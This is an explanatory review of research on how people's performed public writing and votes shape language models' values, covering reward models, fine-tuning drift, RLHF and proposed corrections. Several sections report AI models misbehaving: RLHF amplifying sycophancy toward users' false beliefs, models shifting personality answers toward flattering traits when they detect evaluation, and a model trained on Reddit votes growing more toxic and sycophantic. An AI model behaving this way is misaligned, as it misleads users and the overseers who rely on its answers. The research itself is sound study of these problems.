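In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi, a model that gives moral judgments on everyday situations, on 1.7 million judgments from existing datasets. Crowdworkers supplied those judgments, although Delphi is sometimes thought to have learned its morals from Reddit users. One of the datasets, which Forbes and colleagues (2020) describe in *Social Chemistry 101*, takes 30,000 situations from the titles of r/AmItheAsshole posts but doesn't use the community's verdicts.

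Reddit therefore had a more direct influence on which situations Delphi learned about than on what it learned to say about them. Using only the titles also removes most of the poster's justification, so a crowdworker who reads "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend" doesn't learn why. Crowdworkers have no forum audience to impress, but evidence from anonymous surveys suggests that they may still want to look good to researchers or to themselves.

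Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of people's moral judgments, not as a guide to what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a model that issues moral judgments can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. The objection applies equally to a model trained on verdicts or upvotes. Even a perfect record of what a community approves of would not show whether its members would approve on reflection, and people who consult the model may take its answers as advice.

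### What highly upvoted comments reveal

If a community's votes express its values, someone who knows those values should be able to predict which comments will be popular. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. Half the comments had scored in the top 5 per cent for their community and half in the bottom 70 per cent. The measure is again how often a model ranks a popular comment above a less popular one, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

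| Method | Correct order |
|---|---|
| Preferring the less toxic comment | 45% |
| GPT-4o, given the comment and a description of the community | 58% |
| GPT-4o, also given Schwartz's theory of values | 60% |
| Best model trained on votes from all 15 communities | 73% |
| Best models trained on one community each | 74% |

In the first row, less toxic comments were slightly less likely to be popular, so approval isn't the same as civility. The last two rows suggest that a model can learn most of what is predictable by training on all the communities together. Training specific to each community added only a point for Goyal and colleagues' strongest type of model, though they emphasise the need for it. Including the comment being replied to made more difference to the small language models they trained, raising one from 65 to 71 per cent.

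Goyal and colleagues also report that models without such training missed over 80 per cent of the popular comments. This is partly because they asked whether each comment was in the community's top 5 per cent, when half of the comments in the test were. A model that picked 5 per cent of the comments at random, to match the question, would miss 95 per cent of the popular ones. The models they prompted, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, are also much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026.

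Schwartz's theory may have helped so little because it is hard to tell which values a short comment expresses, as Epstein and colleagues found with human readers. People may also vote mostly for other reasons. The popular comments that models missed often contained inside references, casual humour or personal experience. Goyal and colleagues summarise an earlier 2026 study that used a language model to identify values in highly upvoted comments and found some at broad, intermediate and local scales. In this line of research, a community's values include whatever its members like to see in a comment. But readers of a personal finance forum may upvote a joke about a mortgage because it is funny and still care far more about security than about pleasure.

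## What tests of trained models show

A consultant who asks a language model what Ruth's town thinks will be misled by distortions in residents' posts only if those distortions survive training. The most direct test would be to collect what the same people write in public and in private about the same subjects, train one model on each collection, and compare the models' answers. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Researchers have varied other things, such as which tweets a model trains on or which pretrained model it starts from. Their experiments can show that training data affects a model, but not that the effects come from people performing for an audience.

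### Training on popular tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, came closest to testing what platforms reward. They continued the pretraining of four small models on tweets, training one copy of each on short tweets with more than 500 likes, replies and other reactions, and another on long tweets with no reactions. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The models then took a multiple-choice personality test, scored from 0 to 100, about what to do in particular situations. The table shows some results for one model, Llama 3 8B.

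| Trait | Before the tweets | After long, unpopular tweets | After short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

The popular tweets had a worse effect on all three traits, but psychopathy still rose about half as much with tweets that nobody had liked. The popular tweets were also much shorter. Xing and colleagues separated the effects of popularity and length on reasoning and found that popularity did more damage, but they don't report separate results for personality. Even a clear effect of popularity wouldn't show that people had written differently to win likes.

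Training on social media posts can also make a model's answers more like people's. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) describes training models on social media data because commercial models tend to avoid giving opinions. The trained models did better on average on SimBench, which tests this similarity, except for one that had already scored well. Posts seem to contain usable information about opinions, but the higher scores don't show whether the models moved closer to what people say in public or to what they think in private.

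### Love, freedom and the choice of base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on human comparisons. If only those comparisons shaped the result, the choice of starting model wouldn't matter. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

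A reward model can score any response, even a single word, so the researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared how the models ranked two groups of words that psychologists had compiled. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

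Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as one would expect if the models ranked the ideas differently rather than giving some words higher scores whatever the question.

Llama-based models had more agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers than Gemma-based models did, but they still had more communion words than agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

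Christian and colleagues looked for the difference at earlier stages of training. They first measured how probable each word was as an answer in Llama and Gemma models that had been trained to follow instructions but not to act as reward models, and found the same contrast. It also appeared in the versions that had only been pretrained.

They then looked for the words that most distinguished the two families, using the score

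½(p + q) · ln(q / p),

where p is the probability that a Gemma model gives a word as its answer and q is the probability that a Llama model does. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the score is 0.48. If p is 0.00001 and q is 0.001, the ratio is much larger but the score is only 0.002, because neither model would be likely to give that answer. In a comparison of two small models on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

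To see whether human comparisons could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Across datasets of different sizes, counteracting the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Many comparison datasets are larger than that, but size may not be enough. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two families after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from another team showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities.

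These results are good evidence that a reward model's scores don't come only from the people who made the comparisons. They are much weaker evidence about what in pretraining caused the difference, because Christian and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data. They compared finished models from two companies, which could differ in many ways besides their training text. Forum posts could have contributed, but so could books, news or the companies' filters. One-word answers also reveal little about how a model would respond when freedom and love conflict.

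### The polite-speech model applied to language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied trade-offs more directly. They gave language models scenarios like the one about Bob's poem and fitted the polite-speech model to the replies to estimate the weight of being informative, being kind and giving a particular impression in each language model's choices.

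Researchers trained every combination of two starting models (one Qwen and one Llama), two feedback datasets and two training methods. The biggest changes came in the first quarter of training. After that, the Qwen versions still put more weight on information and less on presentation than the Llama versions, whichever dataset they were trained on. Feedback that emphasised harmlessness increased the weight the models put on kindness, while feedback that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions increased the weight they put on information.

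Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the feedback dataset. Their experiment supports the claim about the base model better than the claim about pretraining data. Both starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so the difference between them could come from pretraining or from what their developers did afterwards. The training method also affected one estimate, the mix of honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project. One method brought all the models to about the same mix, while the other left the two model families with different mixes.

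The researchers also told commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to make the listener feel good. The fitted weight on presentation rose, the weight on information fell, and the models' behaviour changed more than people's did with the same goal. One would expect this if the models had learned how people talk when they want to seem kind. But the weights only summarise a pattern of choices, so a large weight on presentation doesn't mean a model cares how it looks.

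### What later training changes

Other experiments suggest that training after pretraining has more influence. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 contentious topics at many points during training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They started with pretrained models and first trained them on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

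When a small Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, most of it in the first tenth of that training. When the same model learned from Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, neutral answers hardly increased but supportive ones rose by 15 points. The examples differed in the same way, as about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The makers of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to take positions on immigration.

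Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on human or synthetic preferences between pairs of answers and report little further change. That description seems fair for abortion but less so for climate change, where two of the three methods increased supportive answers by 20 and 27 points. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mostly in style. When they built pairs of answers with opposite positions, one method, direct preference optimization (DPO), changed the model's answers much more. As with the votes on mathematics, a model seems to learn from many comparisons what a good answer looks like but little about which values to favour.

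These results don't contradict those of Christian and colleagues. Fine-tuning can shift two families of models in the same direction and still leave a difference between them. The two studies also measured different things, and a model can rank "freedom" above "love" while remaining neutral on immigration.

### When the training data are lopsided

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that an imbalance in the data causes an imbalance in the model. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They then built 11 sets of training examples, raising the share that reflected one group's majority answer from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. Because they controlled this share and kept the questions the same, differences between the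 resulting models are probably due to the mixture.

For each model, they counted how often its answer matched each group's majority and calculated

agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2).

Suppose 60 per cent of the training examples reflect the Democratic answer. If the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 75 questions and the Republican answer to 25, its agreement score is 0.75, and it has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points.

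Liu and colleagues tried five sequences of training methods on three pretrained models, and every combination amplified the imbalance in the training data on questions that the training had covered in different words. On questions it hadn't covered, the models moved towards the group with more examples, but less strongly. Beyond a split of about 70 to 30, making the data more lopsided had little further effect on those questions.

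Always choosing the most likely answer could explain part of the amplification. A model that learns to assign one answer a 60 per cent probability would then give that answer every time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the probabilities of all the answers. Amplification was much weaker when models reasoned before answering, and agreement then roughly followed the share of examples in the data.

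When a model already leaned towards one group, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture removed the preference. DPO on an even mixture left it mostly in place, and correcting a strong preference required a clear majority of examples from the other side.

The preferences could also spread through text that expressed no opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer general test questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the leanings of the models that wrote the answers. Removing political posts from a dataset may therefore not remove all political preferences if another model wrote part of the remaining text.

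These results suggest that a model fine-tuned on the signed posts about the shelter in Ruth's town, 80 per cent of which were favourable, could give answers even more favourable than the posts. However, Liu and colleagues used survey answers and chose the imbalance themselves. Their experiment shows that models can exaggerate an imbalance in their training data, whatever its cause.

### How a small tilt in the reward grows

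Another kind of amplification occurs when developers train a model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain it with a formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the formula applies to any feature that a response either has or lacks.

Let p be the share of responses that have the feature before this training, r the reward for a response, and β the strength of the optimisation, meaning how strongly the training favours high rewards over staying close to the original model. The change in the share is

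p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among responses with the feature, m₀ is the average among responses without it, and Z is the average among all responses. The share rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller. If the original model almost always or almost never produces the feature, p(1 − p) is small, which limits the change.

Suppose judges choose an agreeable reply over a corrective one 55 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. If every agreeable reply gets a reward of 0.2 and every corrective one gets 0, the formula gives these results.

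| Strength of optimisation, β | Agreeable replies, starting from 50% | Agreeable replies, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% |

The judges' preference is slight in every row. The model becomes much more agreeable than they asked for because stronger optimisation favours higher-reward responses more heavily, however small the difference in reward.

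Real rewards vary within each group, which makes prediction harder. The direction of change depends on which group has the higher average reward when optimisation is weak, but under strong optimisation a few agreeable replies with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh a lower average. The formula also assumes that training finds the ideal solution, which real training only approximates.

To measure how often reward models favour agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

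They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. The more replies it wrote, the more often the chosen one agreed with the user on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and the less often on questions where it favoured correction. Optimisation can therefore also amplify a small bias towards honesty.

The same process could exaggerate the considerate tone of Ruth's post if a reward model scored that tone slightly higher, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test tone. They suggest that a judge might prefer agreement because it seems more supportive, or because the judge shares the user's misconception. Only the first reason has much to do with how people present themselves.

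### Answers that look good

Some researchers have tested whether models describe themselves flatteringly, as people do in surveys. In an early study, Salecha and colleagues (2024) found that models answering personality questionnaires could detect that they were being evaluated and shifted their answers towards more desirable traits, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026).

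Okada and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. They had each model play 50 invented characters with known personalities and told it to answer a questionnaire either honestly or to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress made the answers significantly more flattering in all 45 comparisons, which covered five traits in each of the nine models. When the models instead had to choose between two statements that were about equally flattering, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. This format was somewhat worse at recovering the characters' intended personalities.

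The models evidently had information about which answers make a good impression and could use it on request. Because the researchers asked for flattering answers, the experiment doesn't show how often models give them unprompted.

In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), Weeber, Hinz and colleagues asked people and 11 models to judge the same descriptions of fictional people. The descriptions varied several characteristics at once, which makes it less obvious to human participants that a study is about prejudice. In one experiment, participants in Germany imagined being landlords and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to invite an applicant to view a property. The table shows how much the rating changed when the applicant was transgender rather than a cisgender man.

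| Who answered | Trans woman | Trans man |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| Llama 70B, pretrained only | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Llama 70B, trained to follow instructions | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained only | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to follow instructions | +0.15 | +0.02 |

Weeber and colleagues suspect that training after pretraining teaches models to respond favourably to words such as "trans". The Llama results fit this explanation, but the Mistral model favoured trans applicants before it was trained to follow instructions. Results from the pretrained models are less certain because these models often gave unusable answers. The researchers did not train any models to test the explanation.

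The same 11 models did worse on two other tests. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer it, they all leaned overall towards the stereotypical answer. When they continued sentences from Wikipedia, they wrote more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans, although by another measure the text about African Americans was more positive in tone. A favourable rating in one test therefore doesn't mean a model will treat a group favourably elsewhere.

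This resembles the public-private gap, but neither test reveals a model's private opinion. The tests differ in task and subject, and two of them also differ from the landlord experiment in language. There is good evidence for Weeber and colleagues' more practical conclusion that a survey method that makes people more candid may not do the same for models.

A tendency to prefer flattering answers could also affect how models interpret people. According to *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferring users' personalities from their stated preferences recognised every high score on a trait but at most 40 per cent of the low ones. For example, it had trouble recognising that someone who liked routine was low in openness. *PACIFIC* attributes this to training on human feedback, which it says taught the model to treat low scores as bad. Whatever the cause, a researcher who used such a model to interpret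 posts could get a more flattering profile than the people posting had presented.

### Groups described from outside

A model can also misrepresent people because outsiders wrote most of the text about them. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared answers from members of a group, from outsiders imitating them, and from GPT-4 when told to answer as a member. In many cases, GPT-4's answers were more similar to the outsiders' answers than to the members'.

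The paper suggests that text mentioning an identity is often about the people who have it rather than by them. For example, white people in the United States may rarely mention that they are white, while others writing about them do. People with impaired vision are often discussed by people who can see. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the study did not change what GPT-4 trained on. The model's later training could also have contributed.

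If it is right, the problem would exist even if everyone wrote candidly. Most posts about the shelter in Ruth's town probably come from people who have homes. A model trained on those posts and asked to speak as someone who needs the shelter might mostly repeat what people with homes imagine that person would say.

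## Proposed corrections and their limits

### Naming the audience

A model trained on unlabelled text about Ruth's shelter blends what residents write under their names with what they say anonymously. One remedy is to label each piece of text, or each vote, with the audience it came from. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tried this in *COMPO*, using more than a million pairs of Reddit comments collected from 187 communities with the Stanford researchers' timing rule. They trained two reward models to pick the comment with more votes. They gave one model only the question and the comments, and gave the other the community's name as well.

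| Subject of the communities | Correct without the name | Correct with the name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The community's name helped a little in every subject. The gain may be small partly because the question often already reveals its community.

The researchers also trained two language models to write replies, only one of which was given the community's name, and asked people which model's reply would get more upvotes there. Raters favoured the model with the name 46.5 per cent of the time and the other model 37.1 per cent of the time. In r/Conservative the figures were 50.6 and 27.6 per cent. Some of this advantage may come from fluency, because raters also flagged fewer of that model's replies as gibberish (14.2 per cent compared with 18.8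 per cent). Many of the raters were not regular members of the communities and prepared by browsing posts and their vote counts for a few minutes.

Later studies also found that knowing the community helps only a little. Goyal and colleagues found that a description of the community made a small model they had trained only one percentage point more accurate at ranking comments. Seeing the comment being answered helped much more. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gave 17 models profiles of Reddit communities and asked which of about four comments each community had preferred. The best model was right 40 per cent of the time, and models did worse on small communities. None of the 17 is close in ability to the strongest models of late 2026. The profiles drew on each community's 50 most upvoted posts, so they describe the community as its most successful posters presented it.

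Labels can also lead a model to learn the wrong thing. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model to predict whether a Reddit comment would do well compared with the comment it answered. Adding labels for the community and time of posting improved its predictions by 3 to 4 per cent. But a small Falcon model trained with this better predictor became more toxic and more sycophantic than it had been at the start, whereas training with the unlabelled predictor had made it less of both. Results for a second model were mixed. Scott and Roberts suspect that the reward model had learned which communities and hours bring votes, regardless of what a comment says. Kumar, Park and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing comments from the same thread, and therefore the same community.

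Even a perfect label of this kind identifies only the audience a writer was addressing, not what she would have said without one. A model that learns from it therefore becomes better at predicting what will be popular on the town's page. To learn how public and private statements differ, a model also needs text labelled as private, which Reddit can't supply. Kumar, Park and colleagues add that Reddit reports only vote totals, so the data doesn't capture members who disagree with their community's majority.

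### Counting people instead of posts

Researchers can also stop prolific authors from dominating the data. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) describes a sample of 10,000 accounts drawn from 4.3 million on Twitter, in which an account's chance of selection was inversely proportional to how often it tweeted. This roughly cancels the advantage that busy accounts have in a random sample of tweets.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, apply the same idea to the people whose choices train a model. Their training penalty is

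(1/Z) · Σ wᵢ · (average penalty on person i's comparisons),

where the sum runs over people, wᵢ is person i's weight and Z is the total of the weights. Because the formula averages each person's comparisons first, someone who made 500 has no more influence than someone who made five. The weight is the person's chance of selection in a lottery like those that choose members of citizens' assemblies, designed here to produce panels that resemble American adults in age, religion, education and four other characteristics.

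Sana and colleagues compared the trained models with 75 principles from a representative American panel. Models trained only on the choices of one such panel of 145 members matched the principles best. Models trained on everyone's choices did better with the weights than without them.

A small example shows what this kind of correction can and can't do. Suppose 100 residents post about the shelter. Ten enthusiasts write nine favourable posts each, and the other 90 write one each. Of those 90, 40 support the shelter and 50 oppose it, but 20 of the opponents write something favourable to keep the peace.

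| What the researcher counts | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Every post equally | 83% |
| Every author equally | 70% |
| Private views | 50% |

Reweighting removes the enthusiasts' extra influence but not the other 20 points. The 20 reluctant opponents wrote the same sort of thing as the supporters, so nothing in their posts indicates that they should be weighted differently.

Weights can't recover the views of people who post nothing. A researcher can give more weight to similar people who did post, but this assumes that the two groups hold similar views. Morales and Samahita's experiment suggests otherwise, since people with conservative answers were less willing to publish them. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) points out that no weight can correct for a group with no respondents, and that uneven weights make estimates less precise. If the standard deviation of the weights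 is c times their average, a sample of N people is only as precise as an unweighted sample of N/(1 + c²). When c is 1.4, this reduces the effective sample size by about two thirds.

Matching on demographics may also miss the relevant differences between people. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) instead selects invented characters so that their personalities match the spread of answers in a very large personality survey. This captures those differences better, but any self-flattery in the survey answers carries over to the characters.

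The most impressive result for reweighting comes from an election. Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, had GPT-4o read the profiles and posts of 1,054 users of X in October 2024 and infer their characteristics and voting intentions. After Cerina adjusted the results to represent the population, they gave the correct winner in 50 of 51 presidential contests (the states and Washington, DC). Assuming that every state would vote as it did in 2020 would have given 45 correct winners, and GPT-4o's instructions included each state's 2020 result. Still, posts from about a thousand people predicted a secret ballot as well as many conventional polls did. Voting is a favourable case, because predicting a vote requires knowing only which side someone is on. Braghieri's students usually revealed their side in public too, but they overstated how strongly they felt.

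### Asking people directly

Researchers can learn what people value when they aren't performing by asking them in private. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, did this with more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to build the Re³Culture dataset. Participants chose realistic situations they considered important in their culture, ranked the values at stake, and then wrote a response. They gave their own views and, separately, the views they believed their community expected, even if they disagreed with those views.

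The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. Yao and colleagues also asked language models to answer as members of these cultures. In nearly every culture, the models' answers were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants valued themselves. We would expect this if the models had learned from people writing to suit an audience, but the study didn't vary the models' training data, so other stages of training could be responsible.

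The study also gives reasons to ask about particular situations. When two values were at stake, a participant's answers to a general values questionnaire predicted which one they would put first only about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The software that translated participants' own lists of values into Schwartz's ten may explain part of this weakness. But priorities did change with the subject. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions about law and rights, and much less on questions about how to live their own lives.

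Asking people which of two responses they prefer is a poor substitute for asking about values. Yao and colleagues examined people's explanations of their preferences in an existing collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness.

Privacy alone may do little to change how people behave. According to *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026), people on X did not engage more with content that might embarrass them once others could no longer see who had liked a post. Concern for their reputation may not have been holding them back, or they may have kept behaving as if others could see.

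Some people also have no settled view to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up an opinion from whatever came to mind. In two datasets of judgments about language models' responses, some people answered inconsistently, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

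Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions on different days and in different words, and giving less weight to answers that change. If Ruth supports the shelter in March and opposes it in May, either answer alone is weak evidence of what she values. But this check doesn't detect habitual self-presentation, because someone who gives the flattering answer every time is consistent. It may also discount the answers of someone who is torn between two values.

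Considered values require reflection as well as privacy, so there is a case for letting people deliberate before they answer. Re³Culture encourages some reflection by having participants name and rank the relevant values before they respond. However, the rankings constrain the responses only loosely. A language model judged 95.3 per cent of responses consistent with participants' value rankings, and still judged 84.5 per cent consistent after the researchers swapped each participant's top two values.

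Group discussion can go further, since neighbours may raise facts and objections that Ruth hadn't considered. But it also brings back the audience. If she praises the shelter after hearing eight people praise it, they may have changed her mind or only what she is willing to say. Secret ballots before and after the discussion would help show which. Sana and colleagues use the lottery from citizens' assemblies without the discussion, so their results support choosing participants more fairly but are not evidence about deliberation.

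### Changing what the reward favours

Developers can also accept that people's judgments are skewed and try to limit what a model learns from them. Keeping forum posts out of a model's training isn't enough. Scott and Roberts used their reward model, which had learned from Reddit votes, to train six language models on ordinary chatbot conversations. All six got worse at avoiding common misconceptions, although their general knowledge hardly changed. Shapira and colleagues prove that if judges tend to favour answers that affirm a user's position, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will also reward agreement.

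Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, replace the single score of an ordinary reward model with separate scores for a list of behaviours. They derived 329 behaviours from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and used 89 in their experiments. A language model scores each response on each behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. Developers can then see what the reward favours and change one weight without collecting new judgments.

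Sycophancy is hard to score from a single response, because a model that agrees with a user might have given the same answer if the user had stated no opinion. The researchers therefore remove the user's opinion from the request, generate new responses, and score how much the substance changes. They estimated the initial weights from rankings by the three models they were training, which had read the constitution. The weight on sycophancy was positive for one of the three, Google's Gemma, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy.

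The sign of the weight on the sycophancy score matters. Suppose Ruth asks for comments on her plan for the shelter, and the reward is half the accuracy score, plus half the score for a considerate tone, plus a weight times the sycophancy score.

| Response | Accuracy | Considerate tone | Sycophancy | Reward if the weight is 0.1 | Reward if the weight is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
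| Candid | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With the positive weight, training favours flattery, and with the negative one it favours candour.

Gaebler and colleagues tested the penalty by having models rate the same piece of writing out of five after a user said they liked it and after a user said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially narrowed the difference between the two ratings in all three models, even for a type of writing not included in training. Some difference remained, partly because the scoring was imprecise.

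This test for sycophancy requires running the model again without the user's opinion, but nobody can check how Ruth would have acted without her neighbours. The penalty can therefore stop a model from adjusting its views to suit the user, but the model keeps the considerate manner it learned from people who were writing for one another. A developer could reduce the weight on that manner, but would first have to decide how much of it is for show and how much is ordinary courtesy. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't control behaviours missing from the list or settle whose priorities a model should follow.

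### Comparing words with deeds

Researchers can also use what people give up as evidence. In the shelter example, reading more of Ruth's posts could not raise the posts' correlation with her attitude above 0.71. Suppose a researcher also knows about an anonymous donation, which reflects her attitude with an error as large as her adjustment for her audience. The benefit of averaging the posts and the donation depends on how closely their errors are related.

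| Correlation between the two errors | Correlation of the average with her attitude |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.71 |

If the error in a donation is unrelated to the error in Ruth's posts, that one donation adds more evidence of what she values than a thousand more posts would. It adds less if she both posts and gives partly to think well of herself, because the two errors are then related.

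Behaviour can also mislead researchers about what people value. Ruth may still be paying £10 a month to a charity she stopped caring about years ago, because cancelling is a nuisance. Her neighbour may gamble away money he wants to save for his daughter's education. A researcher who inferred his values from his spending would conclude that he values excitement over his family, but on reflection he would say that he had given in to temptation.

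Comparing people is also difficult, because how much a person sacrifices depends on how much money or time they have. A resident who gives £100 out of a spare £2,000 gives ten times as much as one who gives £10 out of a spare £50, but a smaller share of their spare money (5% against 20%). Someone with two jobs may give no time at all to a cause she cares about deeply.

The same costly act can also serve different values. One resident may fund a homeless shelter out of concern for homeless people, and another because he wants them to stop sleeping outside his shop. If donors' names will appear on a plaque, either resident may be giving to gain a good reputation. Studying what people do as well as what they say makes it easier to test assumptions about how they pursue their goals. For example, researchers can check whether people who praise generosity still give when nobody will know. But Armstrong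 and Mindermann's result means that researchers still need such assumptions.

### Reasons to keep performed text

The corrections so far mostly treat performance as an error to remove, but public posts are also evidence of norms, which a system that serves many people should take into account. Yao and colleagues argue that individual preferences can't determine how to behave when relationships and shared expectations matter. If Ruth wants help with a speech about the shelter, a model with information about what her neighbours say in public will be more useful to her than one with information only about how they voted. Even Reddit votes, a crude measure of approval, seem to contain some information about what suits an occasion. Training with these votes on ordinary conversations made all six of Scott and Roberts's models better at recognising humour, though by less than two percentage points.

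Public text also records people's ideals. A man who praises patience online and shouts at his children may sincerely believe that he ought to be patient. If so, his post may be closer to his considered values than his conduct at home is. A model that learned only from private remarks and spending records would learn about people's lapses along with their candid opinions.

People may be wrong about the norms they are following. They can mistake a loud minority for the majority, or assume that everyone else means what they post. Yao and colleagues warn that people's accounts of what their community expects may favour its most visible norms, repeat stereotypes, and lag behind changes in what members personally value. Suppose 60 of 100 residents privately worry about the street, but residents guess, on average, that only 20 do. A model trained on their cheerful posts might wrongly answer that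 few people are worried. Residents who believed that answer would keep posting cheerfully, and later models trained on those posts would repeat the error.

A mistaken norm still has effects. A resident who mentions the worry may be scolded, even by people who share it. A model helping her write a post should be able to warn her of this without telling her that her neighbours disagree with her. For that, its developers need the two answers that Yao and colleagues collected separately, what people think and what they guess others think. Posts alone don't provide either. In this example, 60 residents say they are worried and the average guess is 20, so residents underestimate the number of worried people by 40 on average.
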